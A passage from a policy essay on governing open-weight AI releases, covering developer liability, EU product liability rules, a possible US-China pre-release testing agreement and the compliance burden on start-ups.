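**Liability** works through money, so it depends on how much the developer has. If a court finds the developer responsible with probability p, the damage is D and the developer can pay at most A, then

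expected payment = p × min(D, A)

Suppose an attack does $10 billion of damage, the developer has $500 million, and the victims have a 10 per cent chance of winning in court. The developer's expected payment is $50 million, or 0.5 per cent of the damage. Victims would struggle to improve those odds, because they would have to show which model the attacker used and that it made a difference to the attack.

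From 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules apply to software, including AI, but they exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers may not be able to rely on that exclusion. The White House's earlier idea of making American hosts responsible would give victims someone they could feasibly sue. It would also make hosts wary of hosting harmless models, especially those from small developers that cannot offer any guarantee.

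**An understanding between the US and China** would be more useful before the release than after it. In September the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A modest agreement could commit each government to having its developers test models for hacking and biological risks before publishing the weights. This promise would be unusually easy to check, because the other government could download the published model and test it. Neither side would have to open its data centres to inspectors, which an agreement about private models would require.

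After a breach, the two governments could work together to remove the model from their platforms and warn the operators of critical systems. If the developer were in a third country, they could also apply pressure together. They still could not recover copies already made, so an agreement would need both governments to stop a bad release in advance.

### Who bears the burden

Safety rules can help the companies that ask for them. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views on safety, but points out that OpenAI and Anthropic spend huge sums, want to raise money from the public, and are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Large companies can also absorb the cost of lawyers, auditors and a two-month delay more easily than start-ups can.

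The size of this burden depends on how governments write the rules. The computing for a test can be cheap. For example, UK AISI's ten attempts at a simulated network cost about $850 with an Opus model at list prices. Expert staff and waiting time cost far more. A government could pay for the testers, meet firm deadlines and set the threshold above the models that people can already download, so that a start-up adapting one of those models would face no new duty. The government should also write the standard itself, because Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google can contribute expertise to a scale for jailbreaks but compete with companies that the scale may affect.

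The Cato Institute sees government favouritism as a greater danger than open weights, though it accepts that Chinese models in certain infrastructure may raise valid questions. According to another Just Security article, shutting down American open-weight development would leave much of the world to build on Chinese models, probably without slowing China. These are strong objections to a ban, but they are weaker against a test that most models would pass, as long as it is quick and does not apply only to American developers.

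Critics are also right that the September accord and the voluntary tests bind only companies that choose to cooperate. Compulsory rules can also reach companies that don't, because training a frontier model takes so much money and hardware that a careless developer is likely to be a company with investors and customers. Z.ai is publicly traded, and Hindustan Times reported that Moonshot AI plans to list in Hong Kong. Losing access to European customers or American cloud services would hurt both companies.

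That pressure does not work on someone who publishes stolen weights anonymously, or on a state that wants the model to spread. It will also weaken as the cost of training a model of a given ability falls and smaller groups can afford it. Rules on release are therefore most useful for the first few models to reach a dangerous new level of ability, while only a few companies can build them.
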